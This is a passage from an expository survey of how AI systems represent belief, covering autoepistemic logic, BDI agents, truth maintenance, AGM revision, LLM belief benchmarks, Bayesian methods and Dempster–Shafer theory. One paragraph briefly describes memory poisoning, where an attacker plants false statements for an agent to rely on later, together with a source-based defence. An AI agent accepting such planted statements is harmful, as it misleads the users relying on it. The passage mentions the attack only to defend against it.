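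Moore called this autoepistemic reasoning. An autoepistemic conclusion can't be false if its premises are true, unlike the conclusion of one of Reiter's default rules. If the agent discovers it has a brother, it must still withdraw the conclusion, because the premise that *Lb* is false no longer holds.

Moore also defined which beliefs an ideal agent could hold on the basis of a set of premises *A*. They form a set *T* such that

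$$T = \{\varphi : A \cup \{L\psi : \psi \in T\} \cup \{\neg L\psi : \psi \notin T\} \models \varphi\}$$

Moore assumed an agent with perfect introspection, which believes exactly what follows from its premises together with a complete and correct list of what it does and doesn't believe.

Suppose the harbour authority's system receives a notice whenever an official is dismissed. If it has no notice about Mara Lind, it can conclude that she hasn't been dismissed, because it would have a notice if she had been. It can't reason this way about her birthday if its directory has gaps, because the premise "if it were March 12, I would believe it" is then false. The closed-world assumption in effect adopts such a premise for every simple statement. A designer could instead write a rule that the system answers "I don't know" whenever there is no date it believes to be her birthday.

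Moore's definition also allows beliefs that are supported only by themselves. Suppose an agent's only premise is *Lp* → *p*, "if I believe that her birthday is March 12, then it is". Two sets of beliefs satisfy the definition. In one, the agent has no opinion on whether her birthday is March 12. In the other, it believes *p*, which makes *Lp* true, and *p* then follows from the premise. Later logicians proposed stricter definitions to exclude such cases.

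### Agents that act, and computers that share information

An agent also has to decide what to do. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are more than strong desires, because they commit an agent to a plan and limit what else it considers. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this idea into a logic in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), where BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. Each has its own operator and its own arrows between worlds, and each world branches into alternative futures. Because the three are separate, an agent can intend to have a tooth filled and believe that this will hurt without intending the pain.

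A program built on this design updates its beliefs when new events occur, uses its beliefs and goals to generate possible plans, then commits to one and carries it out until the plan succeeds or there is reason to drop it. But Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* (1995) heavily simplified the logic for practical use. It stored beliefs as plain facts about the current state of the world, with no "or" and no "if". Such a store can hold "Mara Lind's birthday is March 30" but not "it is either March 12 or March 30", so it loses some of the distinctions that the possible worlds were meant to capture.

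Researchers in distributed systems, networks of computers that cooperate by exchanging messages, continued to define knowledge using possible worlds. In work first presented in 1984, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses defined knowledge so that an outside observer could ascribe it to a computer. A computer knows a proposition if the proposition is true in every possible history of the network that would leave that computer in the same local state. The computer doesn't have to store a sentence or prove anything, so their definition fits Newell's idea of ascribing knowledge without first finding a representation of it.

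On this definition, axiom 5 holds automatically. A system that would be in the same state whatever Mara Lind's birthday was counts as knowing that it doesn't know the date. It can still print "March 12", because the definition doesn't connect this "knowledge" to the output. The same would be true of a language model whose training text, and therefore weights, would have been the same whatever her birthday was. So when someone claims that a system knows its own limits, it matters whether they have only described its state from the outside or have found something in it that changes its answers.

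The logic can also describe what groups know. If one office knows the month of Mara Lind's birthday and another knows the day, neither knows the date, but together they have distributed knowledge of it. A proposition is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses illustrated this with two generals who can win only by attacking together, and whose messengers may be captured. The sender of the last message never knows whether it arrived, so no number of confirmations can make the time of the attack common knowledge.

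### Whether language models keep belief and truth apart

A system that answers questions about people has to apply these distinctions to its users. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and others built the KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation) benchmark to test whether language models can do this. It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In some tasks the model must judge whether a statement is true, and in others whether a person believes it. Some questions are nested, such as whether a statement is true given that James knows that Mary knows it. The answer is yes, which follows from applying axiom T twice. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) reported results for 15 models, and a later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covered 24.

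The most striking failures came in a task where the user states a belief and then asks "Do I believe that?", with "yes", "no" and "undeterminable" as options. The right answer is always yes. In the 2024 version, models confirmed 92.1% of true beliefs but only 54.4% of false ones. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, confirmed 98.2% of true beliefs and 64.4% of false ones. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a Nature Asia press release on the published version, reports that models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. Yet the newer models judged the truth of the statements correctly more than 91% of the time.

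Zou gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that this is a myth, instead of answering 10%.

A model that answers "no, you don't believe that" because the statement is false is reasoning as if T held for belief, since "if someone believes it, it is true" is equivalent to "if it is false, nobody believes it". But the third-person results count against a general confusion between belief and truth. When asked whether Mary believes something, the newer models lost only 1.6% in accuracy on false beliefs, although the older ones lost 15.5%. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence against it. The study gave 18 smaller open models false statements in 19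 kinds of wording and checked which ones the models went along with. Reports of belief, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London", were among the least persuasive. If the models had treated belief as implying truth, we would expect such reports to be much more persuasive.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, argue that the models check whether the claim is true when they should report the belief. They repeated the first-person task on 10 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. This gap ranged from 50 points with "I vaguely remember" to minus 14 with "I seriously doubt", where models were less accurate on true claims. When models mainly checked the facts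 in their written reasoning before answering, they got 25.1% of the false-claim questions right, against 75.8% otherwise.

Nguyen and Salim then tested different instructions. Across four expressions, including "I believe" and "I think", telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, and telling them to check lowered it to 37.2%. This is good evidence that the models can often do the task and that the original benchmark understated their ability. It isn't conclusive, because the right answer is always "yes", so an instruction that made models more agreeable would also raise the score. Nguyen and Salim suggest adding questions like "Do I not believe X?" They also tested no closed frontier models, so their explanation may not apply to the strongest systems.

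The wording of the task probably contributes too. People who have just said what they believe rarely ask whether they believe it, so a reader could reasonably take the question as a request to check the claim. Still, a system that takes notes for a doctor has to record what the patient believes, even if it is false.

The philosopher G. E. Moore made famous the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." In notation this is *p* ∧ ¬*Bp*, which is consistent, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. But the speaker cannot consistently believe the whole sentence. If she did, she would believe *p*, and by axiom 4 for belief she would believe that she believes it. She would also believe that she doesn't believe it, and axiom D rules out holding both beliefs.

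Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave such sentences to 12 models. Like people, the models mostly rated them as less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions. Their ratings also depended on whether the speaker was making an assertion. When the speaker was reading the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points without step-by-step reasoning and by 53 with it, much more than for the control sentences.

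The researchers then asked each model what it would say in various states of evidence and belief, and separately, which of those states a speaker could be in if she said the odd sentence. The two sets of answers didn't match, and step-by-step reasoning made mismatches more common. In the written reasoning of some models, including the Qwen family and Claude Haiku 5.5, the name "Moore" appeared more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences and applied it as a rule without working out what the speaker must believe.

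## Belief as a conclusion with recorded reasons

The formula *Bp* can represent that a system believes Mara Lind's birthday is March 14, but not why. Suppose the system got the date from the city register, and an auditor later shows that the register is a forgery. The system should then stop giving the date and drop anything it inferred from it. To do this, it needs a record of which beliefs depend on the register.

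In 1979, Jon Doyle, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program for keeping such records, which he called a truth maintenance system. It follows what philosophers call the foundations approach, in which a system should hold a belief if and only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992), Doyle prefers the name "reason maintenance", which is more accurate because the program checks neither truth nor logical consistency.

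### Doyle's truth maintenance system

The system works alongside a problem solver, which is the program that actually draws conclusions. For each item the problem solver handles, such as a belief, a rule or a plan, the truth maintenance system keeps a node. For each inference it keeps a justification of the form

$$(I, O, c)$$

where *I* and *O* are lists of nodes and *c* is the conclusion. The system must hold *c* if it holds every node in *I*, the "inlist", and no node in *O*, the "outlist". It labels each node "in" if it holds it and "out" if it doesn't. A node that is out merely lacks a working justification, and the program need not believe that it is false.

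In the example, the outlist contains the possibility of forgery:

| Node | Justification | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: The register gives March 14 as Mara Lind's birthday | ({}, {}, A) | in | in |
| F: The register is forged | none before the audit, then ({}, {}, F) | out | in |
| D: Her birthday is March 14 | ({A}, {F}, D) | in | out |
| M: Her birthday is in March | ({D}, {}, M) | in | out |
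| C: The office will send her a card on March 14 | ({D}, {}, C) | in | out |

When the auditor reports, the problem solver adds a justification for F with two empty lists, which makes F a premise. The system labels F "in" and follows the recorded links from F to D, and from D to M and C. D's only justification now fails because F is on its outlist. The system finds no other working justification for D, M or C, so it labels all three "out". Node A stays "in" because the forged register still gives that date. If asked for the birthday, the program has no date to offer and can answer "unknown".

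If a hospital record had also given March 14, D would have had a second justification, and D, M and C would all have stayed in. If the auditor retracts the report, the system labels F out and D comes back in. The problem solver doesn't have to repeat any inference, because the justifications are still stored.

A node also needs non-circular support. Suppose the staff directory copied its date from the register, the city website copied the directory, and a clerk then cited the website as a second source for the directory. If the register is discredited, the directory and the website still support each other. Doyle's system labels both out, because it requires every belief to have a non-circular argument that ends in premises or in certain nodes being out. This requirement excludes the kind of self-supporting belief that Moore's autoepistemic logic allowed.

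The justifications don't always determine a single labelling. With the pair ({}, {α}, β) and ({}, {β}, α), the program may hold α or β but not both. With ({}, {α}, α) as the only justification, no labelling works, because if α is out, the program must hold it, and if α is in, it loses its only support. Where several labellings are possible, the system tries to change as few labels as it can, but it only approximates the minimum because finding it exactly takes too long. When every outlist is empty, relabelling time grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. When some outlists are not empty, the known upper limit is exponential.

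The system can't read its nodes, so the problem solver has to record that "her birthday is March 14" and "her birthday is May 3" together support a contradiction. If someone enters May 3 from a birth certificate, a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking searches the contradiction's support for an assumption to give up, meaning a node that is in only because something else is out. Here the assumption is D. To remove it, the procedure adds a justification for a node on D's outlist, and the only one is F. The program now treats the register as forged, although nobody has examined it. A more careful designer would have put "the register's entry is wrong" on the outlist. If there is no assumption to give up, the procedure leaves both dates and the contradiction in place. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, but this system adds only what its justifications require.

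### Many sets of assumptions at once

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time, which makes it awkward to compare explanations. Johan de Kleer ran into this problem while writing programs that find faults in electronic circuits, because such programs must consider incompatible guesses about which component has failed. In *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), he replaced the in and out labels with a list of the assumptions under which each node holds.

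Let *R* be the assumption that the register is genuine, *H* that the hospital record is accurate, and *B* that the birth certificate is genuine. The labels are then

$$\text{March 14}: \{\{R\}, \{H\}\} \qquad \text{May 3}: \{\{B\}\}$$

Each inner set is an "environment", a set of assumptions from which the node follows. {*R*, *H*} doesn't appear under March 14 because either assumption is enough on its own and the system keeps only the smallest sets. The two dates conflict, so the system records {*R*, *B*} and {*H*, *B*} as "nogoods", sets of assumptions that can't all be true together.

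When the register turns out to be forged, the program drops *R* from the assumptions it is considering and checks whether those that remain contain one of the environments in a node's label. It doesn't have to relabel anything. The birthday is still March 14 under *H* and is May 3 under *B*, and the program can compare the two. The drawback is the number of combinations, since *n* assumptions allow up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> environments, more than a billion for 30 assumptions. De Kleer accepted that his design suits tasks that call for all the solutions, and that Doyle's suits tasks that call for one.

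Both designs save work. In de Kleer's toy puzzle, a program must make three yes-or-no choices, each of which requires it to compute the factorial of a number that is at least 100,000. Trying every combination takes 24 factorial computations, and ordinary backtracking takes 14. Eight of those 14 either repeat earlier work or explore combinations that the program could have ruled out by recording what depended on what.

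### Rebutting and undercutting

The birth certificate and the audit count against March 14 in different ways, for which the philosopher John Pollock gave the standard names. The certificate is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion is false, because it gives another date. The audit is an undercutting defeater, a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. It doesn't make the conclusion any less likely than it was before the evidence came in. Pollock's usual illustration is an object that looks red. If you learn that a red light is shining on it, its appearance no longer shows that it is red, but it may still be red.

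The forgery undercuts the belief that Mara Lind's birthday is March 14 but doesn't show that the belief is false, since a forger may have copied some dates correctly. A program that switched to "her birthday is not March 14" would be making a new mistake. In Doyle's notation, an undercutting defeater is a node on an outlist, while a rebutting defeater produces a contradiction for the backtracking procedure to resolve.

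Pollock built these ideas into OSCAR, a general reasoning program he developed over many years from the 1980s. OSCAR stores its arguments as a graph with links for support and defeat, and works out which conclusions are left undefeated. A defeater can itself be defeated, so if the auditor turns out to have examined the wrong register, the entry supports March 14 again. When two equally strong arguments rebut each other and nothing else bears on the matter, OSCAR accepts neither conclusion. Doyle's system would choose one of the permitted labellings, which is plainly worse than suspending judgement when the question is someone's birthday.

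OSCAR's conclusions are also provisional because further reasoning may defeat them, even without new evidence. OSCAR counts a conclusion as justified if it is undefeated given the arguments built so far. A program that has to answer now can therefore be justified in saying "March 14" even if its records already contain everything needed to defeat that conclusion.

### Revising beliefs without their reasons

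In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of belief change that doesn't use justifications. The theory, called AGM after their initials, still forms the core of the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences *K* that contains all its logical consequences, so the agent is logically omniscient. Isaac Levi defended this by reading *K* as what the agent is committed to believing.

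The theory has three operations. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction, written *K* ÷ *p*, removes a sentence and adds nothing. Revision, written *K* \* *p*, adds a sentence and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent. With Cn for "all logical consequences of", expansion and revision are

$$K + p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \cup \{p\}) \qquad\qquad K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

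To revise by "her birthday is May 3", the agent first removes the belief that it isn't May 3, then adds that it is. The basic postulates state what any rational revision must satisfy:

| Postulate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K \* p = Cn(K \* p) | The result contains everything that follows from it |
| Success | p ∈ K \* p | The agent accepts the new sentence |
| Inclusion | K \* p ⊆ K + p | Revision adds nothing that expansion wouldn't |
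| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K \* p = K + p | If the new sentence conflicts with nothing, the agent gives nothing up |
| Consistency | K \* p is consistent if p is | A consistent input never leaves a contradiction |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K \* p = K \* q | Wording makes no difference |

Success is the most controversial of these postulates. It requires the agent to believe whatever it is told, including a clerk's typing error. Later theories let the agent weigh new information against its existing beliefs, or accept only sentences from a set classed as credible.

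The postulates are based on the idea of minimal change. Information is hard to acquire, so an agent should give up as little of it as possible. Suppose a system believes that Mara Lind is a harbour inspector and that all harbour inspectors are city officials, but must stop believing that she is a city official. Giving up either of the first two beliefs would be enough, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", roughly how useful they are in inquiry, and giving up the least entrenched. General laws usually rank above single facts, so here the system would give up its belief that she is an inspector.

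The ranking must also determine which other beliefs to drop when one is removed, as justifications did in Doyle's system. Let *p* be "her birthday is March 14" and *q* "her birthday is in March". When *p* is removed, the contraction rule keeps *q* if *p* ranks strictly below "*p* or *q*". Since *p* implies *q*, "*p* or *q*" is equivalent to *q*, so the month is kept whenever it ranks above the date. The rule doesn't consider where the month came from. Removing the date because the register was forged therefore removes the month too only if someone ranked the two exactly equal.

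A postulate for contraction called Recovery causes more trouble. It requires that if an agent removes a sentence and then adds it back, all its old beliefs return:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

The Stanford entry gives a counterexample to Recovery. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child at all. The reader later learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery then requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

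The same thing happens with Mara Lind's birthday. After the audit, the system stops believing that her birthday is in March, so it also drops the belief that it is March 14. A colleague who knows her then mentions that it is in March after all, and the system believes March 14 again, because the contraction left behind the sentence "if her birthday is in March, it is March 14". That sentence came only from the forged register, but no rule of AGM removes it. The system ends up stating the forger's date, in which the month is correct but the day is unsupported.

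One remedy is to apply the operations to a belief base, a smaller set of sentences that the agent holds independently, and to derive everything else from it. If the base contains "March 14" and the month is only a consequence, removing the date removes the month, and Recovery no longer holds. A belief base can also distinguish agents who believe the same things for different reasons. In another of the entry's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will back a subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as separate beliefs, but Bob's second belief depends on his view that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party backs it. When both learn that the party won't back the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

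### Whether to keep the reasons

AGM is usually seen as a coherence theory, on which a belief only has to fit with the agent's other beliefs, wherever it came from. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued for this view from psychology. In experiments, people rarely remember why they believe things, and often go on believing them after the original evidence has been discredited. Harman concluded that people don't keep track of their justifications. He also thought this was reasonable, since a person may go on accepting something until she has a special reason not to. Goldman's case of forgotten evidence supports the same view.

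Gärdenfors also argued that keeping track of sources is "intellectually extremely costly" and has little benefit, because justifications are seldom withdrawn. A belief that has caused no trouble is probably fine even if nobody can say where it came from. He further argued that records of reasons are unnecessary, because an entrenchment ranking can represent those reasons. For example, if Oscar wears his hat only because it is raining, a suitable ranking ensures that an agent who stops believing it is raining also stops believing that Oscar is wearing his hat.

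Doyle replied that people's poor memory for reasons is no argument against building a machine with a better one. He also showed that his system can express Harman's principle. For any belief α, the designer adds the justification

$$(\{\},\ \{\text{"α has been directly challenged"}\},\ \alpha)$$

and α then stands until someone challenges it. On cost, Gärdenfors had offered no figures or comparison. Doyle admitted that he couldn't give a precise analysis of the cost of updating a ranking either, but if the ranking really captures everything in the reasons, keeping it up to date should cost about as much as keeping the reasons. A new inference also arrives as a reason, so it is easier to record it in that form than to work out a new order for all one's beliefs.

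Gärdenfors recognized a further weakness in the claim that rankings can replace reasons. He discussed a definition under which one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first always means giving up the second. This definition allows circular reasons. It also makes "her birthday is in March" a reason for "her birthday is March 14", since nobody can give up the month and keep the date, although the month gives no reason to pick the fourteenth.

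Doyle's argument is more convincing for a machine that takes in other people's records. Suppose the forged register supplied birthdays for 10,000 officials. The dates don't contradict one another or anything else, so a system that checks only for coherence can't find them. A single failed justification can undermine many beliefs at once, even if Gärdenfors is right that justifications seldom fail. His argument is stronger for a system that takes each fact from a different source and rarely receives corrections.

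The two camps also differ less than they seem to. Doyle's system aims at minimal change too, and *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* claims to prove the two theories mathematically equivalent. The claim concerns what each theory can represent, so a designer still has to choose which records to keep. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) argues that AGM isn't a coherence theory at all. A set that contains all its own consequences gives "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France" the same standing as "Paris is the capital of France", and no coherentist thinks that the first helps to justify the second. In *Belief Revision*, Pollock complained that critics of AGM kept proposing extra postulates, and he doubted that postulates were a fruitful way to study belief revision.

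On the foundations view, a confident falsehood is a belief that the system keeps stating after its support is gone. Before the audit, a system that answers "March 14" has a reason for its answer, and if the date is wrong, the fault is in the register. After the audit, it no longer has that reason, so if it gives the same answer, the fault is in the system. The language model that was never told a date and answers "March 12" is in a worse position, because its answer never had any support.

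### Attaching a belief store to a language model

A language model on its own keeps no list of justifications, so several groups have added an external store of beliefs. An early example is *BeliefBank* (2021). A draft of that work, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), describes a system that leaves the language model unchanged and records its answers in a separate memory. A constraint solver then looks for conflicting answers and flips those that conflict most with the rest. For example, if the model has said that an owl is a bird but has no feathers, and the solver has the rule that birds have feathers, the solver is likely to flip one of the answers. The system also asks the model again about doubtful answers, with related beliefs from the memory included in the prompt. Together, the solver and the repeated questioning made the stored beliefs more consistent.

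This approach is closer to Gärdenfors's than to Doyle's. The memory holds answers and the constraints between them, but no evidence for the answers. If the model answers that Mara Lind's birthday is March 12, the date stays in memory because nothing there conflicts with it. Consistency checks catch errors on subjects where facts constrain one another, such as the features of animals, but are nearly useless for isolated details like birthdays.

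The store makes the demand for consistency easier to apply. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, from a toaster, to which rational norms don't apply. People disagree about whether a bare language model is more like the person or the toaster, but a designer can require the sentences in a store to be consistent.

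Recent work concentrates on agents, language models that carry out long tasks with tools and keep notes between sessions. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) criticizes the usual design, in which the memory is a database of past events. Its own system, Nous, mainly records how each observation changed the agent's beliefs about the world. Nous also limits belief updates according to the source of the information, to defend against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false statements for the agent to rely on later. An agent that followed AGM's Success postulate would accept every planted statement.

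*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) returns to Doyle directly. It proposes that an agent keep the source, version and reason behind each claim, together with any checks that failed earlier and remain unresolved. After a change, the agent should review

$$S_t = \mathrm{Desc}^*(C_t \cup D_{t-1}) \cap V_{\text{artifact}}$$

where *C<sub>t</sub>* is the set of changed sources, *D*<sub>*t*−1</sub> the earlier failed checks, and Desc\* picks out everything downstream of them. The intersection limits the review to the agent's stored artifacts. If the register is in *C<sub>t</sub>*, the review covers the birthday and the plan to send a card, even if the plan belongs to another project. The paper also identifies a cost. Within its formal model, accepting an update only when everything it depends on has passed its checks prevents one form of damage, but it can also hold back useful updates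 whose support nobody has certified yet. That result concerns the model's rules, and doesn't show how often a working agent would record its dependencies correctly. Doyle's problem solver reported every inference as it made it, but a language model may leave out the source it actually relied on or name one it didn't use.

An agent's beliefs may also be stored in several places. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists explicit memory, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and the model's parameters, and notes that this spread makes AGM hard to apply. Suppose an agent deletes the register entry from its notes after the audit. A summary it wrote last month may still describe Mara Lind as "a harbour inspector, born March 14", with no link to the register. If the register was also in the training text, the model may still produce the date after every note and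 summary is deleted, and removing it would then require editing the weights.

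## Belief as a degree of probability

Doyle's program labels a belief "in" or "out", so it can't record that an auditor suspects a forgery. On the Bayesian view, an agent believes each proposition to some degree, called a credence, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Credences should obey the rules of probability. A logical truth should have credence 1, and if two propositions can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true should be the sum of their separate credences. It follows that the credences in a proposition and its denial should add up to 1.

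### Bets and evidence

The best-known argument for these rules goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains it in detail. Its premise is that an agent with credence 0.6 in a proposition regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the proposition is true. In one of the entry's examples, an agent has a credence of 0.51 in both a statement and its denial. A bookmaker sells it a ticket on each for a total of 102 cents. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent loses 2 cents whether or not the statement is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. Anyone whose prices break the rules is vulnerable to a Dutch book. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that anyone whose prices obey the rules is safe from one, at least for a finite number of bets.

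It is less clear that this makes the agent irrational. The agent can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who reversed the bets would give it a certain gain. Ramsey and de Finetti thought the fault was a kind of inconsistency, and the lost money is best seen as a sign of it. The agent pays 102 cents for a pair of tickets that it can see is worth exactly a dollar. The rules also require credence 1 in every logical truth, however hard it is to prove, which is the problem of logical omniscience again.

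The rules also imply how to respond to evidence. Suppose 1% of the city's registers are forgeries, and a test flags 90% of forged registers but also 9% of genuine ones. Of 1,000 registers, 10 are forged, and the test flags 9 of them. It also flags about 89 of the 990 genuine ones. If the test flags the register that contains Mara Lind's birthday, the probability of forgery is therefore 9 in 98. With *F* for "forged" and *E* for "flagged", Bayes' theorem gives

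$$P(F \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(E \mid F)\,P(F) + P(E \mid \neg F)\,P(\neg F)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.09 \times 0.99} \approx 9\%$$

A program that announced a forgery whenever the test flagged a register would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

A flag is ten times as likely for a forged register as for a genuine one, so it raises the odds of forgery from 1:99 to 10:99. A flag from a second, equally good test would raise them to 100:99, a probability of just over 50%, if the two tests make their errors independently. If both tests examine the same patch of ink, the second flag may provide no further evidence.

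### MYCIN's certainty factors

The creators of MYCIN, the program for bacterial infections, thought probability theory too restrictive for medical knowledge. They gave each of its rules a certainty factor between −1 and 1, which represents how much the evidence changes belief in a hypothesis. If two rules with factors *x* and *y* bear on the same hypothesis, the combined factor is

$$\begin{cases} x + y - xy & \text{if both are positive} \\ x + y + xy & \text{if both are negative} \\ \dfrac{x + y}{1 - \min(|x|, |y|)} & \text{if their signs differ} \end{cases}$$

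David Heckerman illustrates this in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a paper from the 1980s. Liking parties has a certainty factor of 0.8 for the hypothesis that someone is an extrovert, and liking solo backpacking trips has a factor of −0.5. Together they give (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If being an extrovert supports doing social work with a factor of 0.4, the program multiplies 0.6 by 0.4 and gets 0.24 for social work.

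MYCIN performed as well as human experts, according to its creators, but Heckerman found that their definition of certainty factors didn't match the way the program combined them. Under the definition, a factor of 0.7 closes 70% of the gap between the current probability and 1, and a factor of −0.5 halves the probability. Starting from 0.4, the positive evidence raises the probability to 0.82 and the negative evidence then lowers it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. The order of the evidence shouldn't change the result, as MYCIN's designers had themselves required.

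Heckerman showed that other definitions avoid this. Under one of them, evidence that multiplies the odds by λ has a certainty factor of (λ − 1)/(λ + 1). The forgery test multiplies the odds by ten, so its factor is 9/11, or about 0.82. But a register that it flags is still 91% likely to be genuine. Reading the factor as "82% certain" confuses a change in belief with the belief itself, a mistake that Heckerman thought was common.

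He also showed that MYCIN implicitly assumes that pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Without that assumption, a rule could not keep the same factor whatever else the program has learned. Suppose the staff directory and the city website each support March 14 with a factor of 0.6. MYCIN combines the two factors into 0.84, even if the website copied the date from the directory.

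### Bayesian networks

Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) popularized Bayesian networks, which make such dependencies explicit. A Bayesian network is a graph with a node for each variable and arrows that usually run from causes to effects. The arrows can't form a loop. Each node has a table of its probabilities given the values of the nodes that point to it.

Suppose the register and Mara Lind's birth certificate give different dates. Either the register is forged (*F*) or a clerk made a slip when copying the certificate (*S*). Each has a probability of 10%, independently of the other. For simplicity, either one always produces a conflict between the dates (*C*), and nothing else does. The network is *F* → *C* ← *S*, and it breaks the joint probability into

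$$P(F, S, C) = P(F)\,P(S)\,P(C \mid F, S)$$

The probability of a conflict is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so once the program detects a conflict, the probability of a slip is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53.

| What the program has learned | Probability of forgery | Probability of a slip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
| The dates conflict | 53% | 53% |
| The dates conflict and the register is forged | 100% | 10% |

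Once the program learns of the forgery, it no longer has any reason to suspect the clerk, whereas a rule such as "if the dates conflict, suspect a slip" would still apply. The network also needs fewer numbers than a full table, which has over a million entries for 20 yes-or-no variables. If each node has at most three incoming arrows, 160 numbers are enough. If the designer leaves out an arrow, the network can still count copied evidence twice, but an inspector can see in the graph that the arrow is missing.

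### Ignorance and even odds

Someone who has tested a coin thoroughly and found it fair will give heads a probability of 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about a coin will probably give the same number. Glenn Shafer, building on work by Arthur Dempster, developed a theory in the 1970s that separates the two cases. In Dempster–Shafer theory, evidence distributes a total "mass" of 1 over sets of possibilities, and mass on a set need not divide among its members. Two numbers then describe the support for a proposition *A*:

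$$\mathrm{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \varnothing} m(B)$$

Belief (Bel) in *A* is the total mass that implies *A*, and plausibility (Pl) is the total mass compatible with it. For the tested coin, heads and tails each have mass 0.5, so heads has belief 0.5 and plausibility 0.5. For the unknown coin, all the mass is on the set {heads, tails}, so heads has belief 0 and plausibility 1. A system that was never told Mara Lind's birthday has belief 0 that it is March 12 and belief 0 that it isn't, which is the nearest equivalent of "unknown". Bayesians can reply that their credences also distinguish the coins, but only after more tosses, because ten heads in a row should change one's credence about the unknown coin far more than about the tested one.

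Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses, discarding the products that contradict each other, and scaling up the rest so that they total 1:

$$m_{12}(A) = \frac{1}{1-K} \sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C), \qquad K = \sum_{B \cap C = \varnothing} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, devised an awkward case for this rule, which *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) works through. One doctor gives 99% to meningitis and 1% to a brain tumour. The other gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a brain tumour. The contradictory products add up to

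$$K = 0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.9999$$

Only the tumour remains, with 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dividing by 1 − *K* gives exactly 1, so the program would report a brain tumour as certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. The arithmetic is correct, so if the patient has no tumour, the confident falsehood comes from the rule of combination.

Defenders answer that the rule assumes fully reliable sources. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) explains that an analyst should first discount each source according to its reliability. If each doctor is 90% reliable, the analyst multiplies the doctor's figures by 0.9 and puts the remaining 0.1 on the set of all three diagnoses. Dempster's rule then gives about 47% each to meningitis and concussion and 1% to the tumour, and leaves 5% uncommitted. Another version of the rule skips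 the rescaling and reports the 0.9999 as a measure of contradiction.

Critics find this inadequate. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts that analysts should check the level of conflict, but objects that they have no theory for deciding beforehand when to trust the result. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival rule, complains that one defender, Rolf Haenni, solved a modified version of the example without resolving the original. But the defenders have identified the cause of the problem, which is that each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero, and no amount of support from one source can outweigh a zero from another. Multiplying ordinary probabilities in the same way would also make the tumour certain. If each doctor moved a single percentage point from the preferred diagnosis to the other doctor's, the tumour's probability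 would fall from 100% to about 0.5%. A system should therefore almost never take a source's "0%" literally.

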